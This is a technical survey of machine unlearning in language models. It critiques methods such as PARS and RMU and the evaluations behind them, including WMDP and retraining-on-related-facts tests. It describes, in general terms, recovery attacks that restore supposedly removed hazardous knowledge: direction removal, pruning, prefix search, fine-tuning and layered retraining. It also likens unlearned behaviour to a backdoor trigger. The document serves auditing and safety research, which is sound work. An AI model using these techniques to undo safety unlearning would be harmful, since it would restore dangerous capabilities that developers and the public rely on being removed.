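*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, for linear encoders and classifiers under certain assumptions, there is an encoder that still depends on the unwanted attribute but gives the probe exactly the same accuracy as a clean encoder would. This encoder also separates the main task's classes by a wider margin, so training can produce it instead of the clean one.

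The theorem applies only when the attribute is correlated with the main task on the hardest examples. Kumar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments without that restriction, using the pretrained language model RoBERTa on two tweet tasks like those of Elazar and Goldberg. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce the classifiers' reliance on gender or race. In a test on sentence pairs, it even made a classifier start using an unwanted attribute it had previously not used.

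Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, found a similar result for toxicity. After they trained a language model against toxicity probes, newly trained probes could still detect toxicity with high accuracy. Training against several probes at once added little. Wehner and Fritz welcomed this result because they wanted to keep a working detector, but it would be bad news for an auditor who hoped the training had erased the information.

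Adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the best reader's accuracy, so it cannot supply an upper bound. Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev (2021), in *Fair Normalizing Flows*, get an upper bound by using invertible encoders, which let them calculate the output's exact probability density from the input's. If $\Delta$ is the statistical distance between the encodings of two equally large groups, no reader can identify the group with accuracy above $(1+\Delta)/2$, so a distance of 0.04 would limit every reader to 52%. But the calculation requires the density of the original data. Balunović and colleagues estimate this density for tables of personal data, so their guarantee holds only for the estimated distribution. Nobody has a comparable density for the activations of a large language model.

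### The same method in a language model

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, bring adversarial removal to unlearning. They had found that probes on a model's intermediate layers could recover answers that the unlearned model no longer gave. Their remedy, probe-adversarial representation suppression (PARS), adds a term for those probes to an existing method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), which makes the forget set's answers less likely. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, the objective is

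$$\min_\theta\left[\mathcal L_f(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_r(\theta)-\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{\ell\in S}\mathcal L_\ell\big(\theta,\phi_\ell^*(\theta)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal L_f$ is the NPO loss on the forget set and $\mathcal L_r$ is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. $S$ is a set of layers, and $\phi_\ell^*$ is the probe that best predicts the forget set's text from layer $\ell$. The minus sign rewards the model for raising that probe's loss, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms. The formula assumes the best possible probe for the current weights, but training a probe can only approximate it.

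Reisizadeh and colleagues tested PARS on two benchmarks. TOFU consists of questions about invented authors, and its score is the percentage of responses that imply the correct answer. For this benchmark, they probed four layers of a 1-billion-parameter model. MUSE-News uses news articles and measures both verbatim recall and knowledge of their content. For this one, they probed layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of a 7-billion-parameter model whose last layer is 31. They then tested relearning with 75 steps of further training on a small part of the forget set.

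| Score (lower is better) | Original model | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, after unlearning | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, after relearning | not tested | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE-News verbatim recall, after unlearning | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| MUSE-News verbatim recall, after relearning | not tested | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE-News knowledge, after unlearning | 63.7 | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| MUSE-News knowledge, after relearning | not tested | 50.1 | 45.3 |

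On TOFU, PARS started 5.6 points ahead of NPO but lost the whole lead after 75 training steps, as one would expect if the extra term had mostly hidden the answers. Of the six methods tested on MUSE-News, PARS had the lowest verbatim recall after relearning. This is an advantage against relearning attacks, but recall still rose from almost nothing to nearly half of the original model's level.

Repeated questioning also recovered much of the material. When each model answered every TOFU question 64 times and only the most revealing answer counted, PARS scored 73.7, NPO 75.9 and the original model 84.3.

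### Are these stronger guarantees?

The abstract of the PARS paper claims "significantly stronger guarantees of erasure" under probing and relearning. The experiments support only the narrower claim that PARS resists some attacks better than the other methods do. The paper's only theorem is about suppressing outputs. It proves that if a model's output layer barely responds to the direction in which a hidden state stores a fact, the output can reveal almost nothing about the fact while the hidden state still contains it. The theorem does not bound how much information remains after PARS is applied.

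Some figures in the paper's text are also much more favourable than those in its tables. The text reports that, after relearning on MUSE-News, PARS shows 61% less verbatim recall and 19% less knowledge than SAM, a method designed to resist relearning. The tabulated scores give 35% and 10%. The text describes forgetting on TOFU as perfect, but the score is 13.0. It also says leakage over 64 answers falls by 82.7%, but a fall from 84.3 to 73.7 is about 13%.

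Models learn some of the deleted text during the relearning test. Two of the other methods ended with verbatim recall of 73.2 and 78.9, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Some of the 26.8 for PARS may therefore be newly learned rather than retained. Separating the two would require putting a model retrained without the forget set through the same 75 steps, and Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report this comparison.

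A retrained reference would also help to interpret the results of a membership test, which scores the probability a model assigns to the least likely words of a deleted text, in standard deviations. On TOFU, the original model scored −1.8, the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3, and PARS −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower as better. But a model that had never seen the text would probably assign it a higher probability than PARS does, and a score this extreme could help an attacker work out which text the developer had tried to delete.

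### What an independent test would need

The auditor should freeze the model and then train new probes on it, as Elazar and Goldberg did. At least some should read layers that the developer did not train against. In one example from the PARS paper, probes at layer 28 recover a correct date from three other unlearned models and nonsense from the PARS model. Layer 28 is one of the four layers where PARS trained the model to defeat such probes, so the example is weak evidence that other probes would also fail.

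The new probes should also differ in architecture. The probes in the PARS paper start as copies of the model's linear output layer, so a test should include nonlinear ones. In an exploratory experiment, Parikh and colleagues applied linear erasure after a random nonlinear transformation. Linear probes then did little better than chance at identifying a patient's sex, but nonlinear probes scored between 0.83 and 0.91, where 0.5 is chance.

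Training a probe on more data would make its failure more informative. Reisizadeh and colleagues train their measuring probes on 80% of the forget set's questions, which is only 320 question-and-answer pairs on TOFU. With so few examples, a probe may fail because it hasn't learned how the model stores the answers. The auditor should add training examples until the probes stop improving, and also test them on facts from another source.

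If the method adds random noise, the probes should also receive several outputs for the same input. Parikh and colleagues found that one noisy method passed when probes received a single output for each X-ray, but failed when the probes could combine several.

Parikh and colleagues also calculated confidence limits for their probes, corrected for having tried many. For one disease, they used an invertible encoder of the kind Balunović and colleagues introduced and probed only the model's final risk score. The upper limit was at most 0.545 in all three training runs, below their threshold of 0.55. This limit accounts for sampling error in the probes they ran, but another kind of probe could still exceed it.

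## One unlearned model, several readings

The PARS experiments dealt with invented authors and news articles. For hazardous knowledge, researchers mostly use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover biology (1,273), cybersecurity (1,987) and chemistry (408). To avoid publishing a guide to weapons, Li and colleagues wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor to the dangerous material, closely related to it or one component of it.

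"The WMDP Benchmark: Measuring and Reducing Malicious Use With Unlearning" introduced the unlearning method RMU along with the benchmark. Several groups have since examined models made by applying RMU to Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and reached very different conclusions about how much hazardous knowledge is left.

### How RMU derails hazardous text

Let $z_\theta(x)$ be the activations that the model in training computes for a text $x$ at one chosen layer, and $z_0(x)$ those of the original model. As Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) write it in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, RMU minimises

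$$\alpha_f\,\mathbb E_{x\in F}\big\|z_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb E_{x\in R}\big\|z_\theta(x)-z_0(x)\big\|^2.$$

Here $F$ is a collection of hazardous text, $R$ is ordinary text from Wikipedia, $u$ is a random direction fixed before training, and $c$ is a length. The first term pushes the activations for all hazardous text toward the same meaningless point. The second keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were.

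Dang and colleagues applied RMU at layer 7 and changed only the weights of layers 5 to 7. The later layers are unchanged, but on hazardous text their input is no longer usable. RMU's objective doesn't require removing answers from the weights, and much of the knowledge may be stored in those later layers. In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, *Forgetting That Sticks* traced the answers to the biology questions mainly to ten layers, all between 14 and 31.

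A single hazardous word can lower an RMU model's accuracy on harmless questions. Dang and colleagues took MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, and replaced one wrong answer in each question with the name of the virus SARS-CoV-2. The original model's accuracy hardly changed, going from 58.4% to 59.8%, but the RMU model's fell from 56.8% to 47.3%. They compare the hazardous words to a backdoor trigger and conclude that current unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

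### The first evidence

The original results looked much better. One version of the WMDP paper reports them for CUT, a method similar to RMU but with a different target vector. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% (guessing gives 25%), while its MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points.

Li and colleagues then trained linear probes to pick the right option from the activations of each layer, training on half of the questions and testing on the other half. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite the same finding for RMU. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for a jailbreak on two prompts. The search jailbroke the original version of a 34-billion-parameter model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced only gibberish after 2,500. They concluded that CUT does more than hide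 the information superficially.

The probes can't support that conclusion. Half of the biology questions provides only about 640 examples to fit the more than 16,000 weights of a four-way linear probe on a layer of 4,096 numbers. Even a perfect probe might have found little in the later layers' activations, because the disruption at an early layer may keep those layers from computing the answer. The weights could still produce the answer once someone removes the disruption.

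### Recovery tests

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tried to remove it, in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They count unlearning as a failure if anyone can recover significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that has little or no mutual information with the deleted knowledge. They ran five kinds of test on the public RMU version of Zephyr-7B:

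- The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to the activations of an earlier layer.
- Direction removal estimates how unlearning shifted the activations and takes out that shift while the model runs.
- Pruning sets to zero a small share of the weights, 0.9% for RMU, on which the unlearning depends.
- Prefix search looks for a string of text that keeps the disruption from starting when it precedes a question.
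- Fine-tuning trains the model slightly further.

The logit lens result was consistent with the earlier probes, with only 31.8% accuracy on the biology questions at the best layer. The other four tests recovered much or nearly all of the lost accuracy. Dang and colleagues later repeated most of the tests on their own RMU model, fitting the tests once on cybersecurity text and once on biology text. The table gives accuracy on the biology questions.

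| Reading | Dang's RMU model, test fitted on cybersecurity text | Dang's RMU model, test fitted on biology text | Public RMU model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before RMU | 64.5% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| RMU model, no recovery test | 28.0% | 28.0% | 29.9% |
| Prefix search | 27.4% | 30.9% | 53.9% |
| Pruning | 53.9% | 57.7% | 54.0% |
| Direction removal | 61.2% | 64.0% | 64.7% |

With 1,273 questions, the sampling error is about 2.5 points either way, so 27.4% and 28.0% are effectively the same result.

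The tests fitted on cybersecurity text provide the best evidence about the weights, because a test fitted on biology text might introduce some of the answers. Directions and weights selected with cybersecurity text can hardly encode the answers to a thousand biology questions, so the recovered answers must come from knowledge that remains in the RMU model. Dang and colleagues tried 25 pruning settings and reported the highest accuracy, but reporting the best result could have raised the accuracy by only a few points, not 26.

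Fine-tuning points the same way. When Łucki and colleagues trained the public RMU model on ten passages from the retain set, which excludes the tested knowledge, its accuracy rose to 61.6%. (Deeb and Roger built a whole test on a similar idea, retraining on facts unrelated to the ones they then ask about.)

Prefix search is the least dependable of these tests. It worked on the public RMU model but failed on the one that Dang and colleagues trained. They also ran the tests on eight other unlearned models. Across all nine models, prefix search fitted on biology text reached between 29.7% and 52.9%, while direction removal always reached at least 55.1%. An auditor who tried only prefix search on Dang's RMU model would have found almost no sign of the knowledge.

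### The same model in bits

These accuracies can be converted into lower bounds on information. If the four options are equally often correct and a reader's error rate is $P_e$, Fano's inequality gives

$$I \ge 2 - H_2(P_e) - P_e\log_2 3.$$

The RMU model answers 28.0% of the questions correctly, which gives a lower bound of 0.003 bits per question out of a possible 2. The original model's answers give 0.50. Fitted on cybersecurity text, the recovery tests give 0.002 bits for prefix search, 0.27 for pruning and 0.42 for direction removal. These tests all start from the same RMU weights and differ only in the reader, yet their highest bound is more than a hundred times their lowest. If 0.003 bits were an upper bound, no reader could answer more than 28% of the questions correctly. A better reader might also raise Goel and colleagues' lower bound of 0.08 bits for another RMU model.

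The recovered bits aren't all hazardous knowledge. A good biology student who has never read about weapons can rule out absurd options, and RMU also blocks the model's ability to do this whenever a question looks hazardous. Direction removal restores both this ability and the hazardous knowledge. Separating the two would require a comparison with a model trained without the hazardous text, and neither set of results includes one.

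### Written answers from hidden layers

Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that linear probes missed the knowledge because they tested only multiple choice. Unlearning can scramble how a model ranks the four answer letters while its activations still contain the words of the answer. They rewrote WMDP's biology questions as open-ended questions and trained a decoder at each layer of unlearned Zephyr-7B models to produce the answer as text. They again trained on 80% of the questions and tested on the rest, and a language model graded the answers from 1 to 4.

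RMU appeared to forget the most on multiple choice, scoring 31.2%, compared with 42.5% for NPO and 41.6% for SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO. But RMU leaked substantially more than the others when the decoders were used. The decoders also recovered a good deal of hazardous content from the hidden layers of NPO and SimNPO, even though their own output was graded close to the bottom of the scale. Reisizadeh and colleagues plot the grades layer by layer without giving figures, so the size of the leak is hard to compare with the accuracies above.

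They suggest that linear probes could miss what a model still remembers, but their own decoder, a retrained copy of the model's output layer, is also linear. Its advantages over the earlier probes are that it learns from whole written answers (about a thousand, if they used the full biology set) and that it writes its own answer one token at a time, with the model computing new activations at every step.

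Training on those answers also makes the result harder to interpret. A decoder that has seen a thousand answers about dangerous biology may write plausible text on the subject regardless of what the model knows, and a lenient grader may give it partial credit. Running the same decoders on a model that never learned the subject would show how much this affects the result, but Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no such control.

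The paper's automatic scoring also looks doubtful on TOFU. The RMU model scored 17.4 with one answer per question, but 96.7 when only the most revealing of 64 answers counted, well above the original model's 84.3. RMU is unlikely to have taught the model more about TOFU's fictional authors, so the scoring program may have accepted some garbled answers.

### The hidden state and the output

The theorem that led Reisizadeh and colleagues to these tests, and then to PARS, concerns the last step of a language model. The final hidden state $R$ passes through a matrix $W$, which gives every possible next word a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all the scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if a step along some direction $v$ in the hidden state raises every score almost equally, the output barely responds to that direction. They measure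 the response by

$$\Delta(v)=\inf_\lambda\|Wv-\lambda\mathbf 1\|_\infty,$$

the largest change in any word's score once the best common shift has been subtracted.

Let $S$ be the content of the answer, $C$ the prompt with the words written so far, and $Z$ the next word. Suppose that $S$ determines the average position $\mu_S$ of the hidden state along $v$, that Gaussian noise with variance $\tau^2$ adds to that position, and that the noise and everything else in the hidden state are independent of $C$ and $S$. If $\Delta(v)\le\varepsilon$, then

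$$I(S;R)\ge\tfrac12\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big),\qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\le\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S),$$

where $N(\mu_S)$ is the entropy power, which equals the variance when $\mu_S$ is Gaussian. With a Gaussian $\mu_S$ of variance 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the hidden state carries at least 2.3 nats about the answer, while the output reveals at most 0.0001 nats beyond what the context gives.

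The basic idea is sound, and a simpler example would be enough to show it. If the output layer doesn't use one of the numbers in the hidden state, that number can store anything. But the theorem's assumptions don't fit a language model well. The theorem requires noise that is independent of the context, but the paper defines the hidden state as a fixed function of the context, so there is no such noise. If the answer has finitely many possible values, such as four options, $N(\mu_S)$ is zero and so is the lower bound.

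The upper bound covers only what the output reveals about $S$ beyond the context. When a question has one correct answer, the context already determines $S$, so this quantity is zero even for a model that answers every question correctly. A small value therefore doesn't establish that the output is safe. The evidence that unlearned models keep information their outputs don't reveal comes from the experiments.

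### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

Li and colleagues write that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference may be reasonable for a model that hasn't undergone unlearning, but it is a poor one for an RMU model, whose score can rise from 28% to 61% without any change to the weights. Li and colleagues also caution that a model with a high score may be unable to combine what it knows into the steps needed to build a weapon.

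The benchmark also leaves out the most dangerous material. While writing it, Li and colleagues set aside 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning with CUT, which supports using the public set as a proxy. The comparison is rough, though, because with 122 questions the sampling error for scores near chance is almost 8 percentage points either way.

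A score near 25% can also mean that unlearning has damaged the whole model. *Forgetting That Sticks* reports that when NPO and similar methods were applied strongly enough to lower Llama-3.1-8B's score on the biology questions to 23–25%, its MMLU score also fell to 20–29.5%. Chance on MMLU is also 25%, so these models had lost most of their general knowledge. CUT did less damage, but it still removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

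### Newer methods

Unlearning methods from 2026 can match or beat RMU's original scores, but those scores don't show whether the knowledge is gone. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced RMU's random target with vectors that represent a concept. Pushing the model's representations of hazardous text toward a vector for truthfulness lowered Zephyr-7B's average score on biology and cybersecurity from 54.4% to 28.2%, and a random vector lowered it to 25.6%. They suggest that a strong enough vector floods the later layers and obscures the knowledge. They did not design these variants to be more robust.

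*Forgetting That Sticks* presents MANSU, a method meant to make unlearning durable. It finds the layers most responsible for the hazardous answers and changes only their weights, making each change large enough to survive compression to 4 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on the biology questions fell by another 4 points after compression, whereas models unlearned with other gradient-based methods regained about 5 to 7 points. The MMLU score stayed within 3 points of the original.

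The paper also proposes a measure of erasure, which compares how much each connection in the relevant layers contributes to the answers before and after unlearning. A large change is evidence that the model no longer produces the answers in the old way. However, the model could still produce them in another way, and the measure isn't a bound on information.

Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Cascade*, start from something closer to what a certificate needs. They define the leftover knowledge as

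$$\sup_{a\in\mathcal A}\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sim}\big(a(Z_\theta(x)),\,y\big)\big],$$

which is the closest match to the deleted answers $y$ that any recovery function $a$ in a family $\mathcal A$ can obtain from the model's internal states $Z_\theta(x)$. An upper bound on this quantity would cover every reader in the family at once. But Yu and colleagues consider it intractable to optimise, because nobody knows the best recovery function. Instead they minimise three substitutes: how much more strongly the deleted material activates certain parts of the network than other text does, how distinct its internal representations are, and how probable the deleted answers are. None of these is an upper bound on the original quantity. Cascade did lower a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, but that is the reading of a single reader, the model's own output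 layer.

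## Testing the weights by retraining on related facts

The recovery tests on RMU models showed that a model can stop giving answers that are still stored in its weights. Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish such hidden knowledge from knowledge that unlearning has removed. It is meant to detect knowledge anywhere in the weights, not only in the activations.

### Removal as zero information

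Removal here has the same meaning as in the example of the World Health Organization's founding year, which could have been 1948 or 1949. If $\theta$ stands for a model's weights after its original training, $U$ for the unlearning process and $Y$ for the answer to a question, Deeb and Roger count the answer as removed if and only if

$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0.$$

So if the unlearned weights reveal anything about which of the two worlds the model was trained in, they still contain some information about the date, even if the model will never state it.

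The definition applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. A model that knows roughly what the organization is can rule out a founding date of a million years ago, and the aim is not to remove that kind of knowledge.

Reisizadeh and colleagues use a weaker standard, which requires only that nobody can recover the answer from the model's outputs or hidden states. A method that disrupts an early layer could meet that standard while later layers still store the answer.

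### How the test works

Nobody can train a large model in both worlds, so Deeb and Roger use many facts in place of many worlds. They choose facts that are nearly independent, so knowing all but one doesn't help anyone guess the last. They split these facts at random into two groups, T and V, and unlearn both. An attacker then retrains the unlearned model on T and measures its accuracy on V. Deeb and Roger call this attack retraining on T, or RTT.

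Earlier relearning tests often retrained a model on the same facts they then asked about, so it was hard to tell whether the model had retained an answer or just learned it. In RTT, the training data, T, contain no answers to the questions in V, so any V answers that return must come from the weights. Retraining on T can bring them back if the unlearning method suppressed all the facts in a similar way, because undoing the suppression for T also undoes it for V.

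The developer's goal is to find the unlearning process that solves

$$\min_U\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb E_{(V,T)}\Big[\text{Accuracy}_V\big(\text{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

The maximum is taken over every possible attack. RTT is one of them, so its accuracy is a lower bound on the accuracy the best attacker could achieve.

### What came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B, using four datasets. The first has questions about the years of major 20th-century events, and the second has MMLU questions grouped into subjects with little overlap. The third, WMDP-Deduped, has the 785 biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP that remained after aggressive filtering to remove near-duplicates and questions that test a skill. The fourth pairs randomly generated names with random birth years. The model could not have seen these pairs in pretraining, so Deeb and Roger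 fine-tuned it on them.

They unlearned plain statements, such as "Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975", but retrained and tested with four-option questions. Each test used 628 facts for retraining and 157 for measurement. They compared RMU with gradient difference, which trains the model to make the forget set less likely and the retain set more likely, and with random incorrect answer, which trains the model on statements containing the wrong options. They tuned each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by at most 5%.

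For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Both accuracies include lucky guesses, so the rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. For example, if the original model scored 65%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean the unlearned model scored 57%. With chance at 25%, the unlearned model would have 32 of the original model's 40 points above chance, or 80%.

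Retraining recovered most of the unlearned event dates even when RMU was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on the retain set to 25%.

On the birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. An accuracy of 35% would be close to that of a model that never learned the birthdays, which reached at most 31.2% after the same retraining. Retraining did recover the answers in an earlier version of the dataset, where some names mistakenly appeared more than once with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger corrected the mistake after a reviewer's question, and the result changed.

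They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes those changes easier to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) supports this for models that process both images and text, where pretrained knowledge took longer to forget than fine-tuned knowledge. It explains the difference by noting that restoring the weights from before fine-tuning removes fine-tuned facts without harming other knowledge, but no such earlier model exists for facts learned in pretraining. Tests on invented facts, such as TOFU's fictional authors, may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

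The size of the difference is less certain. In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) repeated the birthday test on an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3. With five standard unlearning methods, accuracy recovered to between 73.8% and 88.5% after retraining. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer had not removed enough knowledge to begin with, as accuracy was still above 60% before retraining. But with plain gradient ascent, which omits the retain set, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 87.2%.

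### A model known to be hiding something

To check that RTT can detect hidden knowledge, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly had some. They froze the second half of its layers and taught it birthdays until it was 98% accurate. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference, an unlearning method, to the second half. The unlearning could not change the layers that had learned the birthdays, so it could only stop the model from using that knowledge.

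They also made the hiding selective by requiring the model to keep answering questions about other people's birthdays. Unlearning reduced accuracy to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and left it at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

This is good evidence that RTT can find knowledge hidden in this way, though Deeb and Roger say it is unclear how far the result applies to more natural cases. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search over learning rates and training lengths, retraining the RepNoise model recovered as much accuracy as retraining the original model. An auditor who tried only a few settings might have missed this result.

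### What accuracy near chance leaves open

Deeb and Roger write that high accuracy on V means the mutual information must be high. They add, "If the accuracy is close to random chance, mutual information is probably low." The first claim follows from Fano's inequality, provided the facts are independent. The second needs much more support, even if RTT is the only attack considered.

They ran each test with two different choices of V, for a total of 314 measured facts. At 95% confidence, the sampling error in the accuracy is at most

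$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{314}}\approx 0.055,$$

or 5.5 percentage points. If the model knows a share $s$ of the facts outright and guesses the rest from four options, its expected accuracy is $0.25+0.75s$. An increase of 5.5 points corresponds to

$$s=\frac{0.055}{0.75}\approx 7\%.$$

So a model that scores exactly 25% after retraining could still hold roughly 7% of the facts fully intact. That would be about 58 of the 785 questions in WMDP-Deduped. (Near chance the sampling error is slightly smaller, about 4.8 points, which gives 6%.)

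Those facts also contain more information than the accuracy suggests. By Fano's inequality, an accuracy of 30.5% implies only that the model holds at least 0.011 bits per question. But a model that knows 7% of the answers outright holds about 0.15 bits per question on average, since each known answer contributes 2 bits.

The way RTT selects its results adds to the uncertainty. Deeb and Roger report the best score across six learning rates and six training epochs, which probably helps explain why a model that had never learned the birthdays scored 31.2% rather than 25%. Without a correction for this selection, the same score from an unlearned model is compatible with anywhere from none to 16% of the facts being intact.

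Testing more facts would reduce the share that the model could know undetected, but slowly. Even if each of the five splits of WMDP-Deduped served as V in turn, a model that scored 25% could still know up to about 4% of the facts. Reducing this to 1% would take about 13,000 independent facts, far more than the benchmark contains.

These percentages put no limit on knowledge that RTT does not recover. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this and give the example of a method that hides each fact in a separate part of the model, such as a different layer. Retraining on T might then leave the facts in V hidden.

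Deeb and Roger also caution that the test doesn't work for skills such as programming, because it is hard to divide a skill into independent pieces and check whether some return after training on the others. This is a serious gap for hazardous capabilities, since making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as facts. Their other caveat is that safety doesn't strictly require zero information. A model could be safe enough if its knowledge were sufficiently hard to extract, but they note that researchers have often overestimated how hard extraction is.

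### Unlearning built to resist the test

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a method that comes close to hiding facts separately. They suspected that ordinary unlearning creates one shared mechanism that suppresses all the unlearned facts, so retraining on any of them disables it. Their method divides the facts into groups A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. Retraining on C should disable the mechanism from the last stage but leave the one that suppresses only A.

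They applied this to RMU on a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model. Accuracy on A was 26% after retraining on quiz questions from C, compared with 43% for ordinary RMU. The usual reading of RTT would be that the layered model had almost no information about A. But when they retrained it on ordinary text about C, accuracy on A rose to 36%. Some of this gain could come from overlap between the groups, since the researchers split the facts at random. Still, the result shows that a score near chance can depend on the format of the attacker's training data. The protection was also mostly one-way, because retraining on A brought accuracy on C back to at least 50%.

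Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, offer another explanation for why independent facts return. Unlearning a fact also damages general representations that many other facts rely on. In a small Llama model, making "Paris" less likely as the capital of France weakened the link between Spain and Madrid 84% as much as the link between France and Paris. An attacker who trains on other facts from the same field repairs the shared representations, which makes the deleted facts usable again. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result in networks trained on logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses restored an erased one, mainly by moving the weights back along the direction erasure had moved them.

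Sondej and Yang blame the near-total recovery that Deeb and Roger observed on the 5% loss of general performance they allowed. In Sondej and Yang's own 50 unlearning runs, forgetting survived retraining if it happened before general performance fell by 0.1%. Retraining could usually reverse later forgetting. Their method, CIR, filters out the most common directions in the network's activations and gradients before each update, so the update mainly affects what is specific to the fact being unlearned.

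*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined CIR with a training objective that also ignores the most common directions. Guo and colleagues found the groups of layers that seemed to hold the most deleted knowledge and put them into the original model, with its other layers frozen. They then continued unlearning there, so that the other layers could not learn to mask the answers. The table gives the results for both methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Its last column shows the share of facts the model would need to know outright to reach its final accuracy if it guessed the rest.

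| Method and dataset | Original accuracy | After unlearning | After retraining | Share of facts known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, birthdays | 99.3% | 36.9% | 43.9% | 25% |
| Guo, WMDP-Deduped | 65.6% | 29.2% | 38.8% | 18% |
| Guo, event dates | 63.2% | 25.9% | 36.0% | 15% |
| Guo, MMLU | 54.7% | 16.5% | 28.0% | 4% |
| Xiao, WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 9% |
| Xiao, event dates | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% | 8% |
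| Xiao, WMDP biology | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% | 2% |

These results are much better than those for the methods Deeb and Roger tested. The original model's 65.6% on WMDP-Deduped is the score expected from knowing 54% of the answers and guessing the rest, so even the 18% left by the method of Guo and colleagues is a large reduction. But their 16.5% on MMLU is well below the 25% or so that a model with no information would score. This suggests that the model still has information about the right answers and selects against them, so the low score isn't evidence of especially thorough removal.

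The smallest estimates of the share of facts remaining are also the least certain. Sondej and Yang had 112 biology and 165 cybersecurity questions in their final comparison and measured recovery on a fifth of each, or about 22 and 33 questions. If each answer is scored as right or wrong, a model that scores at chance on so few questions could still hold a fifth to a quarter of the facts. Xiao and colleagues filtered the questions in a similar way, so their test sets are probably not much larger.

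Quiz questions can also overstate how much knowledge retraining recovers. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions. Among the 21 on which retraining raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven. The model may have learned to pick long answers. That can't explain the recovery of event dates, where every option is a year.

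### Removed, or out of the attacker's reach?

In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) conclude that robust forgetting is achievable. They avoided facts added by fine-tuning because of the birthday result. They found that an attacker's retraining and four ordinary unlearning methods change a network largely along the same directions. Of the changes they analysed, 33–41% fell along the 50 most prominent directions, compared with about 6% for their RepSelect method, which avoids those directions.

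On the biology questions, a Llama model unlearned with RepSelect gave the correct answer a probability of 1.7%. Retraining on other biology facts raised this to only 3.3%. An attacker who knew how RepSelect worked and retrained only along the directions it had changed reached 2.3%.

This is strong evidence that ordinary fine-tuning on related facts would recover little, but weaker evidence that the information is gone. RepSelect makes its changes where a fine-tuning attacker makes few, so the attack may fail because it doesn't reach them. Sondej and colleagues also chose each method's settings to minimise recovery under the same kind of attack that they then used to measure it. Tuning every method this way keeps the comparison between them fair. But as with networks trained against a probe, a low score under that attack doesn't show how the model would fare against a different one. The researchers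 invite others to design more attacks.

The theory that Xiao and colleagues propose raises the same doubt. They approximate the share of an unlearning change that retraining reverses along direction $k$ as

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the activations vary in that direction, $T_r$ is the number of retraining steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse. By this formula, the changes would survive a short attack but not a sufficiently long one. They add a separate argument that the attacker's training signal averages out in these directions, so that even a long attack would not reliably restore them.

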